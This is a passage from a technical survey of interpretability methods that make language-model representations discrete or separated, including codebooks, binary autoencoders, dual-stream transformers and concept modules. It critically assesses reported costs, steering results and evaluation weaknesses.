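Each segment now depends on both factors. Changing the first segment of "French, past" from 1.41 to −1.41 gives "English, present", so both language and tense change. Changing it to 0 gives (0, 0), which matches none of the four combinations of language and tense.

An encoder could in principle learn to rotate the space until the segments match the factors, and sometimes this lowers the loss. With two codes per segment, all four states can be reconstructed perfectly if the segments match the factors, but the mean squared error is at least 0.67 if each segment mixes them. With three codes per segment (1.41, 0 and −1.41), the mixed arrangement also gives perfect reconstruction, so the loss no longer favors aligning the segments with the factors.

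Segmented codebooks have mostly been used to increase capacity. Kaiser and colleagues introduced them into this line of work to prevent index collapse, and split the vector either by coordinate position or with fixed random projections. Liu and Niehues used 16 segments because their translation model had 16 attention heads. With 10,000 codes per segment, this gave $10^{64}$ possible combinations, and using only 2 or 4 segments made the translations worse in early trials. Neither paper ties a segment to a particular factor.

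### One-bit codes

In the extreme case, every codebook has only two entries and each code is a single bit. The Binary Autoencoder, or BAE, which Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, propose, works much like this, except that it adds the codes together instead of laying them end to end:

$$b = \mathrm{step}(W_{\text{in}}h), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\,b + c.$$

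The step function turns each entry into 1 if it is zero or more and into 0 otherwise, and $c$ is a learned offset. Each bit that is on adds one column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the reconstruction. The BAE describes each 2,048-dimensional hidden state of Llama 3.2-1B with 8,192 bits, so it can represent many factors at once, each with its own bit. Like the lookup, the step function has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

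An ordinary SAE applies its sparsity penalty to one hidden state at a time. This leaves room for features that are active almost everywhere and for others that are never active. The BAE instead looks at a batch of 512 states. With $p_i$ as the share of the batch in which bit $i$ is on, it adds the penalty

$$-\alpha_e\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \;+\; \alpha_c\sum_{i \neq j} |\mathrm{cov}(b_i, b_j)|.$$

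The left-hand sum is an entropy penalty. A bit that is on half the time adds 0.5 to it, and one that is on 1% of the time adds 0.07, so rarely used bits are penalized less. A bit that is always on adds nothing to the sum, but it carries no information. The right-hand sum discourages bits that tend to switch on together. This should help to separate factors, but it has the same problem as NDM. If two factors are correlated in the data, bits that represent them correctly are correlated too, so they are penalized.

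Cho and colleagues compared the BAE with several SAEs of the same size on Llama 3.2-1B and 3B. They had a language model describe what the tokens behind each feature had in common, and then check whether the description fitted other tokens. The score is the share that fitted. These are the results against the SAE that keeps a fixed number of its strongest features:

| Layer | Active features: BAE | SAE | Average score: BAE | SAE |
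|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 3,012 | 3,531 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 4,675 | 3,179 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 5,464 | 3,417 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 6,120 | 2,702 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 9,308 | 3,234 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The BAE found more active features in every layer except the first of these, but its features were on average harder to interpret in all of them. Cho and colleagues suggest that it picks up complex features that are difficult to put into words. Multiplying the number of active features by their average interpretability score still puts the BAE ahead in every layer except layer 5.

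Some of the extra features may be pieces of larger ones. A single bit can't represent a strength, so a continuous attribute such as color has to spread over several bits. In a variant that reads groups of bits as binary numbers, using four bits per group cut the reconstruction error at layer 11 by 40% and the number of active features from 5,464 to 2,841. The variant had just as many directions available, so the drop in active features is consistent with many of the original ones being fragments. Single bits are a natural choice for yes-or-no factors, such as whether a noun is plural.

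### Codes that did not match objects

An earlier study of a game-playing agent gives a reason to doubt that codes become interpretable by themselves. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) examined IRIS, an agent that learns to predict how its environment will change and represents each image with several codes from a codebook of 512. They studied it in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft.

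They recorded 714 games and used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights influential regions of an image, to find what each code responded to. They then cut out those regions and used an image-recognition network to compare them. If a code stood for water, for example, its regions should have resembled one another. A few codes matched something recognisable, such as grass, water, stone or the numbers in the agent's inventory, but for most codes the regions were barely more alike than regions picked at random.

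Eaton and colleagues had to discard 90% of their Grad-CAM maps because they were empty, and they judged similarity with a network trained on photographs rather than game graphics. The study is also from another domain, so its numbers are weak evidence about language models.

Their explanation also applies to codebooks learned on a language model's hidden states. IRIS was trained only to reconstruct the whole image from all the codes together, and each position in the encoder's output had already received information from the entire image. IRIS could therefore spread an object over several codes, or mix several objects in one, without increasing the loss. A language model's hidden state also combines information from many tokens, and VQLC is also trained only for reconstruction. However, VQLC has to reconstruct each token's state from that token's code alone, so it can't spread the information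 in one state over several codes. CLVQ-VAE's decoder receives the codes of the whole text, so CLVQ-VAE could spread information across codes as IRIS does.

The original VQ-VAE removed one factor, the speaker's voice, from its codes with the help of speaker labels. Van den Oord and colleagues trained it on recordings of 109 speakers and gave the decoder the speaker's identity as a separate input, so there was little need to store the voice in the codes. Decoding one person's codes with another person's identity kept the words and changed the voice.

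## Training a model to compute through a codebook

A codebook learned from a frozen model describes hidden states that the model computed without it, so the model may not use anything like those codes. Codebook Features (Tamkin et al.) avoids this problem by inserting codebooks into a pretrained transformer and finetuning the whole network with them in place. Each codebook replaces a component's output with codes, and later layers receive only those codes.

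### The bottleneck and its loss

Every attention head can have its own codebook, which acts on the head's output just before the projection into the residual stream. An MLP layer has one codebook for its whole output. For an activation $a$ and codes $c_1, \dots, c_C$, the model computes

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\|a\|\,\|c_i\|}, \qquad \hat a = \sum_{i \in S} c_i,$$

where $S$ contains the $k$ codes most similar to $a$.

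In the earlier example of codes for language and tense, "French, past" is at (1, 1) and "French, present" is at (1, −1). The activation (0.8, 0.3) has a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the first code and 0.41 to the second. With $k = 1$ the output is the first code, (1, 1), but with $k = 2$ it is the sum of both, (2, 0), which is strongly French and has no tense. The model always adds exactly $k$ codes, even when the later ones match poorly. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the much weaker activation (0.08, 0.03) gives the same outputs.

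The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat a,\ \mathrm{sg}(a)\big), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual cross-entropy for predicting the next token. Training on it alone is unstable because the codes grow longer and longer, since their length has no effect on which ones the model picks. The squared error, which is the codebook loss of the VQ-VAE, keeps the chosen codes close to the activations they replace. Because of the stop-gradient, it moves only the codes, and there is no commitment loss to pull the activations towards them. If the loss also moved the activations, the model could learn to make them easy to compress but worse for predicting text. Tamkin and colleagues found that the stop-gradient was important for preserving the model's abilities.

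A codebook model predicts much less accurately if its weights can't adapt to the codes. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a 24-layer model with attention codebooks predicted 46.2% of next tokens correctly. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the model and trained only the codes, accuracy fell to 31.2%. Training the codes only for reconstruction, much as one does for a frozen model, gave 28.4%. Starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones gave 38.5%.

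### How much information gets through

Eight codes from a codebook of 10,000 can carry about 91 bits:

$$\log_2 \binom{10{,}000}{8} \approx 8\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 8! \approx 106.3 - 15.3 = 91.$$

The subtraction is needed because the order of the codes doesn't matter. A vector of 1,024 16-bit entries takes up 16,384 bits, 180 times as much as the codes. In a summary for the research organisation FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues describe a reduction by a factor of more than 100.

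That comparison makes the reduction look larger than it is. The 24-layer model has 16 heads per layer, each with its own codebook and an output of only 64 entries. The codebook reduces each head's output from 1,024 bits to 91, a factor of about 11. Together, the 16 heads can pass on 1,456 bits per token, well below the 4,096 bits of a vector stored at 4 bits per entry. An MLP codebook with $k = 100$ passes on at most 804 bits for the full 1,024 entries.

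Information can also bypass the codes. When only the attention heads have codebooks, as in the language-model steering experiments, the MLP layers still write unconstrained vectors to the residual stream. The codes then describe only what the heads contribute to the hidden state.

### A test with known states

Tamkin and colleagues built a dataset called TokFSM to check the codes against known factors. They generated it from a finite state machine, a system that moves between a fixed set of states. The machine has 100 states and moves from each one to one of ten others with equal probability. Each state is a two-digit number, and the model receives one digit at a time, so the path 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict well, the model has to infer the current state from its digits and learn which ten states can follow it.

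They trained four-layer transformers with hidden states of 128 entries and let them generate sequences. These are the results in percent:

| Codebooks | $k$ | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.36 | 96.77 |
| Attention only | 1 | 46.33 | 96.39 |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 45.27 | 63.65 |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 46.04 | 76.32 |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 46.32 | 91.53 |
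| Attention and MLP | 128 | 46.38 | 95.82 |

Next-token accuracy is a poor measure of the damage here because the next state is random, so even a perfect model would often guess wrong. Between the first and third rows, accuracy drops by only about one point, while the share of invalid transitions rises from 3% to 36%.

The third row is the model that Tamkin and colleagues studied further. In its last three MLP layers, they found codes that activate on a single state, such as one for the 0 in state 40. Others activate on a state together with the digit that follows it. There are 686 such combinations, far more than the 128 neurons they counted in each MLP layer. Codes detected their states with an average precision of 97.1%, meaning that the machine was in the state 97.1% of the time when the code was active. The best single neuron reached 70.5% when its threshold was set to catch the same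 share of cases.

Single neurons are an easy baseline, because under superposition there is no reason to expect one neuron per state. A linear probe or an SAE would have been a harder test. Tamkin and colleagues provide better evidence with a causal experiment. For 500 random pairs, they replaced the active MLP codes with those of another state and compared the resulting predictions with the model's usual predictions in that other state. The predictions moved most of the way to this target, and became almost identical to it when the codes were for a state plus a digit. Changing a single MLP layer, or all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The model therefore stores a state in several codebooks, and an edit has to change them together.

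Codes also become less specific in later layers, where several states often share a code. States that share a code tend to have similar continuations. The model seems to move from identifying the state to predicting what follows, so a code in a later layer may represent the prediction rather than the state.

Most codes were never active. Only 11 of the 10,000 codes in the first MLP layer's codebook appeared on the test data, and many of the first layer's codes stood for single digits. Starting with fewer codes still reduced accuracy.

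The precision and swap results, which show clean codes, come only from the $k = 1$ model. At the other end of the table, the $k = 128$ model predicts nearly as well as the original, but it sums as many codes as the hidden state has entries.

### What codebooks cost a language model

Tamkin and colleagues finetuned a model with 410 million parameters on WikiText-103, with and without codebooks:

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
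|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, $k = 64$ | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks in 16 segments, $k = 64$ | 2.57 | 48.46% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, $k = 8$ | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks, $k = 100$ | 3.03 | 42.47% |

With $k = 8$, the setting used for interpretation and steering, the 410M model performed like a plain model with 160 million parameters. Its loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74, equivalent to choosing among more than 15 equally likely tokens instead of about 11. The FAR AI summary gives the usual drop in accuracy as less than 5%, which is true in percentage points (3.8) but not as a share of the original accuracy (7.6%). Codebooks reduced performance less in a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Attention codebooks with $k = 8$ raised its loss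 from 1.57 to 1.66, and MLP codebooks with $k = 100$ did not raise it.

The codebooks also take up memory and slow generation. With 24 layers, 16 heads and 10,000 codes of 64 entries each, the attention codebooks contain about 246 million numbers, more than half the size of the model. Generation slowed from 14.8 tokens per second to 4.6, or to 7.2 with a fast search for the nearest codes.

Some of the codes are easy to describe. One activates on the names of months after a preposition, another on names that begin with B. Others activate near their subject rather than on it. In the children's stories, a code for fighting activated on "the" in a sentence about two characters fighting over a thread. This may be because the model stores information at a neighboring token and retrieves it later through attention.

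The codes detected simple text patterns, such as years that begin with 2, with over 30% higher precision on average than the best neuron. But Tamkin and colleagues chose codes that already looked interpretable and then wrote patterns to match them, which they acknowledge may favor the codes. They also concede in a post for the Stanford AI Lab that many codes in the 410M model look uninterpretable at a glance.

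### Steering the topic

To steer, one activates the codes for a topic at every token of the prompt and of the text that follows. Tamkin and colleagues searched for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage, then read examples and kept those that fitted a topic. They tried two strengths. The weaker one replaces only the least similar of a head's eight codes with the topic code, and the stronger one replaces all eight with copies of it. They then counted how many generated texts mentioned the topic:

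| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Movies | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

These effects are large, but every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests only 40 texts per condition. In Tamkin and colleagues' 2024 conference version, codes also change the gender of pronouns.

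The count only measures whether certain words appear. A text counts as being about football if it contains any of eight words, including "goal", "player" and "league". For video games the only word is "game", so an article about a football game would count as being about video games. One text steered towards football begins with the prompt "The war was fought" and soon turns to an American football team of the 1940s. It counts as a success even though it drops the subject of the war.

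The count doesn't measure whether the text still follows its prompt, stays coherent or keeps its tone. Tamkin and colleagues note that steered stories are often incoherent. Applying the word lists for movies and songs to the football texts would have given at least a rough check of selectivity.

The stronger setting is likely to have side effects, because a head whose eight codes are all copies of one code sends the same vector for every token and its normal contribution is lost. For football this happened in 8 of the model's 384 heads. The copies also add up to a vector eight times as long as the code. Choosing between one copy and eight is therefore a choice of strength, though Tamkin and colleagues list not having to try different strengths as an advantage. For football, using eight copies instead of one doubled the effect.

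### Objections to on-or-off codes

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises the method for altering the architecture, slowing generation and relying mainly on qualitative evidence of interpretability. The last criticism is unfair to the state-machine experiments but reasonable for the language models. Eaton and colleagues likewise list Codebook Features among works that infer interpretability from selected examples. Their own game-playing agent learned mostly inconsistent codes.

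Tamkin and colleagues argue for codes that are either on or off because a continuous feature can carry hidden information in its exact strength, so that it seems to have one clear meaning when strongly active but carries something else when weakly active. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tested this argument more directly by setting every active feature to 1, which removes the differences in strength. The experiments used small frozen models and mainly transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. A language model then wrote a description of each feature and tried to identify from it where the feature was active.

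On average, the on-or-off features were at least as easy to describe as the continuous ones, but substituting them into the model harmed its predictions more. They were no longer easier to describe once Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active. Some on-or-off features were active on more than half of all tokens and made no sense to a reader, whereas no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once hidden in weak activations had moved into these frequent features.

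Quirke and colleagues used frozen models, so their result may not carry over to a model that can adapt to its codes. But Tamkin and colleagues also found that a few codes were active extremely often while most were rare, and they did not weight their precision scores by frequency. An average over codes picked for being interpretable could therefore miss the problem Quirke and colleagues found.

### Scaling the bottleneck up

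In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computing resources this approach needs. They train models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with a sparse bottleneck before every MLP. Instead of learning codes, their ParityTransformer computes each feature's direction from the feature's number in binary. Each coordinate is assigned its own subset of the binary digits, and is positive if an even number of them are 1 and negative otherwise. For feature 6, which is 110 in binary, a coordinate assigned the first two digits is positive, and one assigned the first and third is negative.

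With a suitable choice of subsets, any two directions have a dot product of at most

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt d} + \frac1d,$$

which is about 0.04 for a hidden state of $d = 2{,}048$ entries. The scheme can produce up to $d^2$ directions, and the model never has to store them. It also saves time by scoring a small set of features first and then only the "children" of the active ones.

An ordinary bottleneck that scores every feature, as Codebook Features does, slowed training by a factor of 3 to 16 in tests and ran out of memory at the largest size. The ParityTransformer was only 1.2 to 2.1 times slower per token than a plain transformer, but its 1.3B model needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss that a plain model reached with 3 billion. Together, the slowdown and the extra data make training to the same loss take 8–14 times as long.

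In return, Mack and colleagues got features that were better for editing than those of SAEs trained on plain models. In three tasks, including the one with Mary and John, it took fewer edits to change the model's answer. Steering also put more of the chosen concept into the text, with a language-model judge giving a peak score of about 0.23, against 0.18 for the SAEs, and fluency declined more slowly as the strength increased. Mack and colleagues suggest that later bottlenecks discard the parts of an edit that don't belong to any strongly active feature. Absorption nearly disappeared, but the features were harder to describe, scoring 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of SAE.

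These comparisons use models with matching loss, so the plain models were trained on far less text. With equal training compute, a plain model would predict better, and SAEs trained on it might do better too.

The ParityTransformer also gives up the discreteness that Tamkin and colleagues cared about, because its features have continuous strengths, positive or negative. Mack and colleagues found that the positive and negative sides of a feature usually stood for unrelated things, so they had to treat them as separate features. Tamkin and colleagues had warned that one direction can hold two features in this way. Still, the result with fixed directions suggests that the benefit comes from making the model compute through a sparse set of features, and that learning the codes may matter less.

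### ConceptLM predicts codes for a different purpose

A codebook inside a language model need not be there for interpretability. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, use one to improve predictions. Their ConceptLM has an extra task besides predicting the next token, which is to predict a summary of the next four:

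1. Near the bottom of the network, average the hidden states of each group of four tokens. Liu and colleagues call this average a concept.
2. Cut the average into segments, one for each attention head, and match each segment to the nearest of its 64 codes. This lookup serves only to train the codes.
3. From the earlier averages, predict a weight $w_n^s$ for every code $e_n^s$ of segment $s$, and blend the codes: $\hat c^s = \sum_n w_n^s e_n^s$.
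4. Join the blended segments and add the result to the hidden states from which the model predicts the coming tokens.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NCP}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual loss for the next token, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCP}}$ is the squared distance between the predicted average and the real one, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}}$ trains the codes.

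ConceptLM adds a weighted blend of codes to the tokens' continuous hidden states without replacing them, so its codebook is not a bottleneck. The blend is also continuous. If a segment has the codes 1 and −1, for example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.2, which matches neither, so there is no definite code to read or swap. Despite the model's name, training does not require the codes to represent concepts. Twelve segments of 64 codes allow about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ combinations, more than the roughly $6.3 \times 10^{18}$ four-token strings possible with a vocabulary of 50,000, so the codes could encode the exact tokens. Liu and colleagues do not test what the codes mean.

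ConceptLM's gains in prediction are modest. It raised the average score on nine tasks from 43.9 to 45.1 for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 47.5 to 48.3 for Pythia-410M. ContextLM, a similar model that predicts upcoming context without codes, scored 45.0 and 48.2, so most of the gain at these sizes doesn't depend on the codebook. The codes made more difference in Pythia-160M, where ConceptLM scored 42.9 and ContextLM scored 42.0. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 47.6 on four tasks after further training with ConceptLM, and 47.5 after further training without it.

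### When the loss is worth paying

Finetuning with codebooks produces a new model, so it doesn't help someone who has to examine a model already in use. It is also currently hard to justify for a large general-purpose model. Even the less compute-intensive ParityTransformer multiplies training compute by at least eight, and its largest version has 1.3 billion parameters. Guaranteeing that nothing bypasses the codes requires codebooks on every component, and with $k = 1$, a model set up this way broke the rules of a simple state machine a third of the time.

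The loss of accuracy from codebooks is easier to accept in a small model with a narrow job, where a user may care more about reliably turning a topic on than about the last few points of accuracy. The fair alternative is a plain 160M model with an SAE, which predicts about as well as the 410M model with codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues did not run this comparison. Using codebooks only in the attention layers had almost no effect on the state-machine model's accuracy, but the states were mainly represented in the MLP layers, so this version would have left out the most important codes.

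Research models are the clearest case for this kind of training, because they don't need to perform well. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains a model in which each MLP's output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron, so other interpretability methods can be tested on how well they recover those vectors. On average, the vectors a transcoder found had a 53% higher cosine similarity to the true ones than the vectors an SAE found. This comparison isn't possible in an ordinary language model, because its true features are unknown.

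## Building separation into the architecture or the training

Codebooks make a model compute with a finite list of vectors. Other methods reserve separate places for factors during training but leave the hidden states continuous, so a factor can still vary in strength. One design restricts which components may write to which part of the hidden state. Another rewrites the last hidden state as a sum of labelled and unlabelled concepts. A third adds loss terms that pull a chosen concept towards a chosen direction. These designs differ in how much of the separation the architecture enforces. A loss term only encourages separation, so training can leave factors partly mixed if that improves predictions.

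### Two streams in one hidden state

In an ordinary transformer, attention and MLP layers add their outputs to the same residual stream. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split this stream into two vectors of full width, $x = x_t + x_e$. The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token's embedding, and only attention writes to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only the MLPs write to it. Leaving out normalization, each layer computes

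$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{Attn}(x_t + x_e,\; x_t), \qquad x_e \leftarrow x_e + \mathrm{MLP}(x_t + x_e).$$

Attention has two inputs because each head uses the sum of both streams to determine which tokens to attend to, but copies content only from the token stream.

The architecture therefore separates writing but not reading. The MLPs read both streams, so anything in the token stream can reappear in the context stream. The barrier is stronger in the other direction because attention copies only from the token stream, so that stream only ever contains transformed mixtures of token embeddings. Information can still leak from the context stream, though, because it can influence the proportions of the mixture. For example, an MLP that has detected sarcasm can't write this to the token stream, but a head in the next layer can attend to one token if the text is sarcastic and to another if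 it isn't.

The streams also separate information by its origin, not its meaning, and no label or loss term puts tense in one stream and topic in the other. When Kerce and Fox removed the token stream from a trained model, the loss rose by 36%. Removing the context stream raised it by only 9.5%, so the model evidently relies more on the token stream. The smaller increase could mean that the context stream adds little, or that the token stream duplicates some of its information.

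### Limiting how attention heads mix

Kerce and Fox also divide each stream into channels, one per attention head, and limit how the layers may mix them. With eight channels of 64 entries, a projection can take one of three main forms:

- *Dense*: every entry can influence every other, as in an ordinary transformer. This takes 262,144 weights.
- *Independent*: each channel has its own 64 × 64 matrix, and nothing passes between channels. This takes 32,768 weights.
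- *Kronecker*: each output channel is a weighted sum of whole input channels, with one number per pair. This takes 64 weights, which form a readable table of how strongly each head's channel feeds each other one.

Kerce and Fox describe Kronecker mixing as a looser version of independent mixing, but it is stricter in one respect, because it can't rearrange the entries within a channel. They compared the options in small models trained on grade-school teaching material:

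| Attention | MLP | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

They recommend the version in the second row. It keeps the MLPs dense, so a factor that attention holds in one channel can spread to all the others at the next MLP. Preventing that spread accounts for more than half of the performance lost under full independence. Even the version in the last row isn't fully separated, because all four versions compute attention patterns from a dense mixture of every channel.

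The percentages understate how much worse the models get, because loss is logarithmic. Going from 2.42 to 2.62 is like choosing among 14 equally likely tokens instead of 11. The dense model in the first row also already has two streams, so the table leaves out the increase in loss from using two streams instead of one. In a separate comparison with a different vocabulary and less training, a single-stream model had a loss of 2.58 and a two-stream model 2.67. If the two increases add up, the recommended version's loss is about 6% higher than an ordinary transformer's, and the fully independent version's is about 12% higher.

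A variant that never updates the token stream did equally well, with a loss of 2.66. It keeps an exact record of the original token, but attention then has to write to the context stream along with the MLPs.

In return, heads seem to specialise more. In 48.3% of samples, one head in the model with independent attention picked out the word that a pronoun or description referred to, while several heads in the dense model each did so in 25–30%. This result comes from one task and a model of 29 million parameters (the paper also gives 23 million). Kerce and Fox warn that the drawbacks may grow in larger models trained on more varied text.

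### A concept module before the output

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, separate information by meaning. Their main model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens a block at a time. They also tested the method on ordinary language models. After the last layer, a concept module splits the hidden state $h$ into three parts:

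$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j.$$

Each of the 33,732 known concepts has a learned direction $K_i$ and a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The 101,196 unknown concepts work the same way but have no labels. The residual $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$ is what remains. The output layer is linear, so each next-token score is an exact sum of contributions from the individual concepts and the residual.

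The sum $\bar h$ equals $h$ exactly because $\varepsilon$ makes up any difference left by the other two parts, so it would be just as exact with random concept directions. The architecture provides places for the concepts, but the training losses determine whether they are filled with meaningful ones.

The *concept loss* trains each $k_i$ to match labels that another model assigned to passages. Each label covers a whole passage, typically 150 tokens or somewhat more, so the loss only requires the concept to be active somewhere in it. The *reconstruction loss* trains $\hat u$ to match what remains of $h$ after subtracting the labelled concepts. Training also randomly drops parts of $\varepsilon$, so that predictions depend less on it. The *independence loss* discourages $\hat u$ from repeating what $\hat k$ already contains.

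### What the independence loss separates

For $M$ masked tokens and a hidden state of $d$ entries, the independence loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(M-1)}\,\big\|\Psi^\top \Phi\big\|_F^2.$$

Each row of $\Phi$ is a token's $\hat k$ vector, and the matching row of $\Psi$ is that token's $\hat u$ vector, both with the averages subtracted. Up to constant factors, $\Psi^\top\Phi$ contains the covariance of every entry of $\hat u$ with every entry of $\hat k$, and the loss is the sum of the squares of these covariances. The loss adjusts only the unknown concepts, so the known ones don't have to move away from their labels.

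Zero covariance is weaker than independence. Suppose a known concept has strength 0, 0.5 or 1 equally often, and an unknown one has strength 1, 0 and 1 in the same three cases. Their covariance is zero, yet when the unknown strength is 0, we can infer that the known strength is 0.5. Madsen and colleagues argue that linear independence is the right target because the output layer is also linear. Their argument is reasonable for explaining a single prediction. But the loss penalizes an unlabelled factor that accompanies a labelled one, so it has the same difficulty with correlated factors as neighbor distance minimization and the Binary Autoencoder.

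A bigger limitation is that the loss compares only the sum of the known concepts with the sum of the unknown ones, so it doesn't separate French from past tense if both are known. Madsen and colleagues write that the module "sidesteps superposition by construction" because each concept has its own direction. However, 33,732 directions can't all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions. Their root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.015, by the bound given earlier for toy models. For the unknown concepts it is at least 0.06, because the model saves memory by building all of their directions from 256 shared ones. A concept direction from the module therefore has to pass the same test of selectivity as any other steering vector.

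In practice, the independence loss also didn't stay low. It rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, when the model had to predict from heavily masked text and used its own concept predictions more often in place of the labels. To counter this, Madsen and colleagues added a term that penalises covariance between $\hat k$ and the residual. These are their measurements after each stage of training:

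| | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of prediction through concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |

The paper describes the last change in independence loss as a decrease, but the loss increased. It is hard to say how much overlap a value of 2.863 represents, because doubling the lengths of $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ would multiply the loss by 16 without changing how well one predicts the other. Still, the instruction-tuned model, which is meant for answering users, had the worst value of the three.

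### How information gets around the concepts

Setting the strength of a known concept, such as football, to zero removes exactly $k_iK_i$ from the hidden state. But information about football may also be in the unknown concepts or the residual, and both reach the output. The module acts only after the last layer, so the layers below it can mix football with anything else.

Removing the residual would close one of these routes. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell from about 36% to 31%. They kept the residual and report how much of each prediction goes through the concepts instead. If the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual add $a$, $b$ and $c$ to a token's score, the share is

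$$\frac{|a| + |b|}{|a| + |b| + |c|}.$$

The 89.3% in the table is generous for two reasons. It includes the unknown concepts, whose meanings someone still has to work out, and the paper doesn't report the share of the known concepts alone. It also ignores signs. If the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the net score comes entirely from the residual, but the formula gives 10/11, or 91%.

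A known concept can also carry information unrelated to its label. Because the strength $k_i$ is continuous, a concept labelled "sports" could, in the paper's example, also carry information about gender. This concept leakage resembles the hidden signals that Tamkin and colleagues wanted to prevent with on-or-off codes. To counter it, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones during pretraining, always at first and later half the time. This helped the concepts keep their meaning. When a trial reduced the replacement to zero, a language-model judge rated the match between concepts and their most strongly boosted tokens at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when it stayed at half. The final stages of training phase out the replacement because labels won't be available when the model is in use. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics tests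 whether changing one concept also changes another factor.

A concept could have its own direction and still not respond to steering. When Madsen and colleagues added concepts' directions to the hidden state after pretraining, about a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strong the addition. Steering these concepts required extra training phases that rewarded the model for responding.

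### What the concept module costs

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module, starting from backbones of 10 million to 5 billion parameters. The module's share of all parameters falls from about 89% in the smallest model to about 4% in Steerling-8B, because its list of concepts stays the same size while the rest of the model grows.

They conclude that the module raises the loss by a small amount that stays fixed with scale, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They report that the exponent describing how quickly loss falls with compute changes from −0.060 to −0.070 for ordinary language models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. Such a change would mean that the gap shrinks with scale. They suspect that the slopes are steeper because the large module handicaps the smallest models. The largest compute budget for the concept models in this comparison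 was also only 31 times the smallest, although the paper describes a range of three orders of magnitude.

Steerling-8B has no counterpart trained without the module, so the module's effect on performance at that size is unknown. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 61.8% for LLaDA 8B (another diffusion model) and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA. The other models had different training data and 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so these gaps can't be attributed to the module alone.

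### Fixing one concept to one direction

A developer may care about only a few concepts. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) label examples of one concept and let training arrange the rest of the space. They tested the method on small autoencoders that compress an RGB color into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it.

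The network scales the compressed vector to length 1, giving $\hat z$. Red gets the direction $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, and training adds two terms to the reconstruction loss:

$$1 - \hat z \cdot v \;\;\text{(examples labelled red)}, \qquad \text{average of } (\hat z_i \cdot \hat z_j)^{100} \;\;\text{(all pairs in a batch)}.$$

The first pulls red towards its anchor. The second spreads the colors out, and its high power means it affects only near-duplicates. A pair with a similarity of 0.99 contributes 0.37, and one with 0.9 contributes almost nothing. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had a red label.

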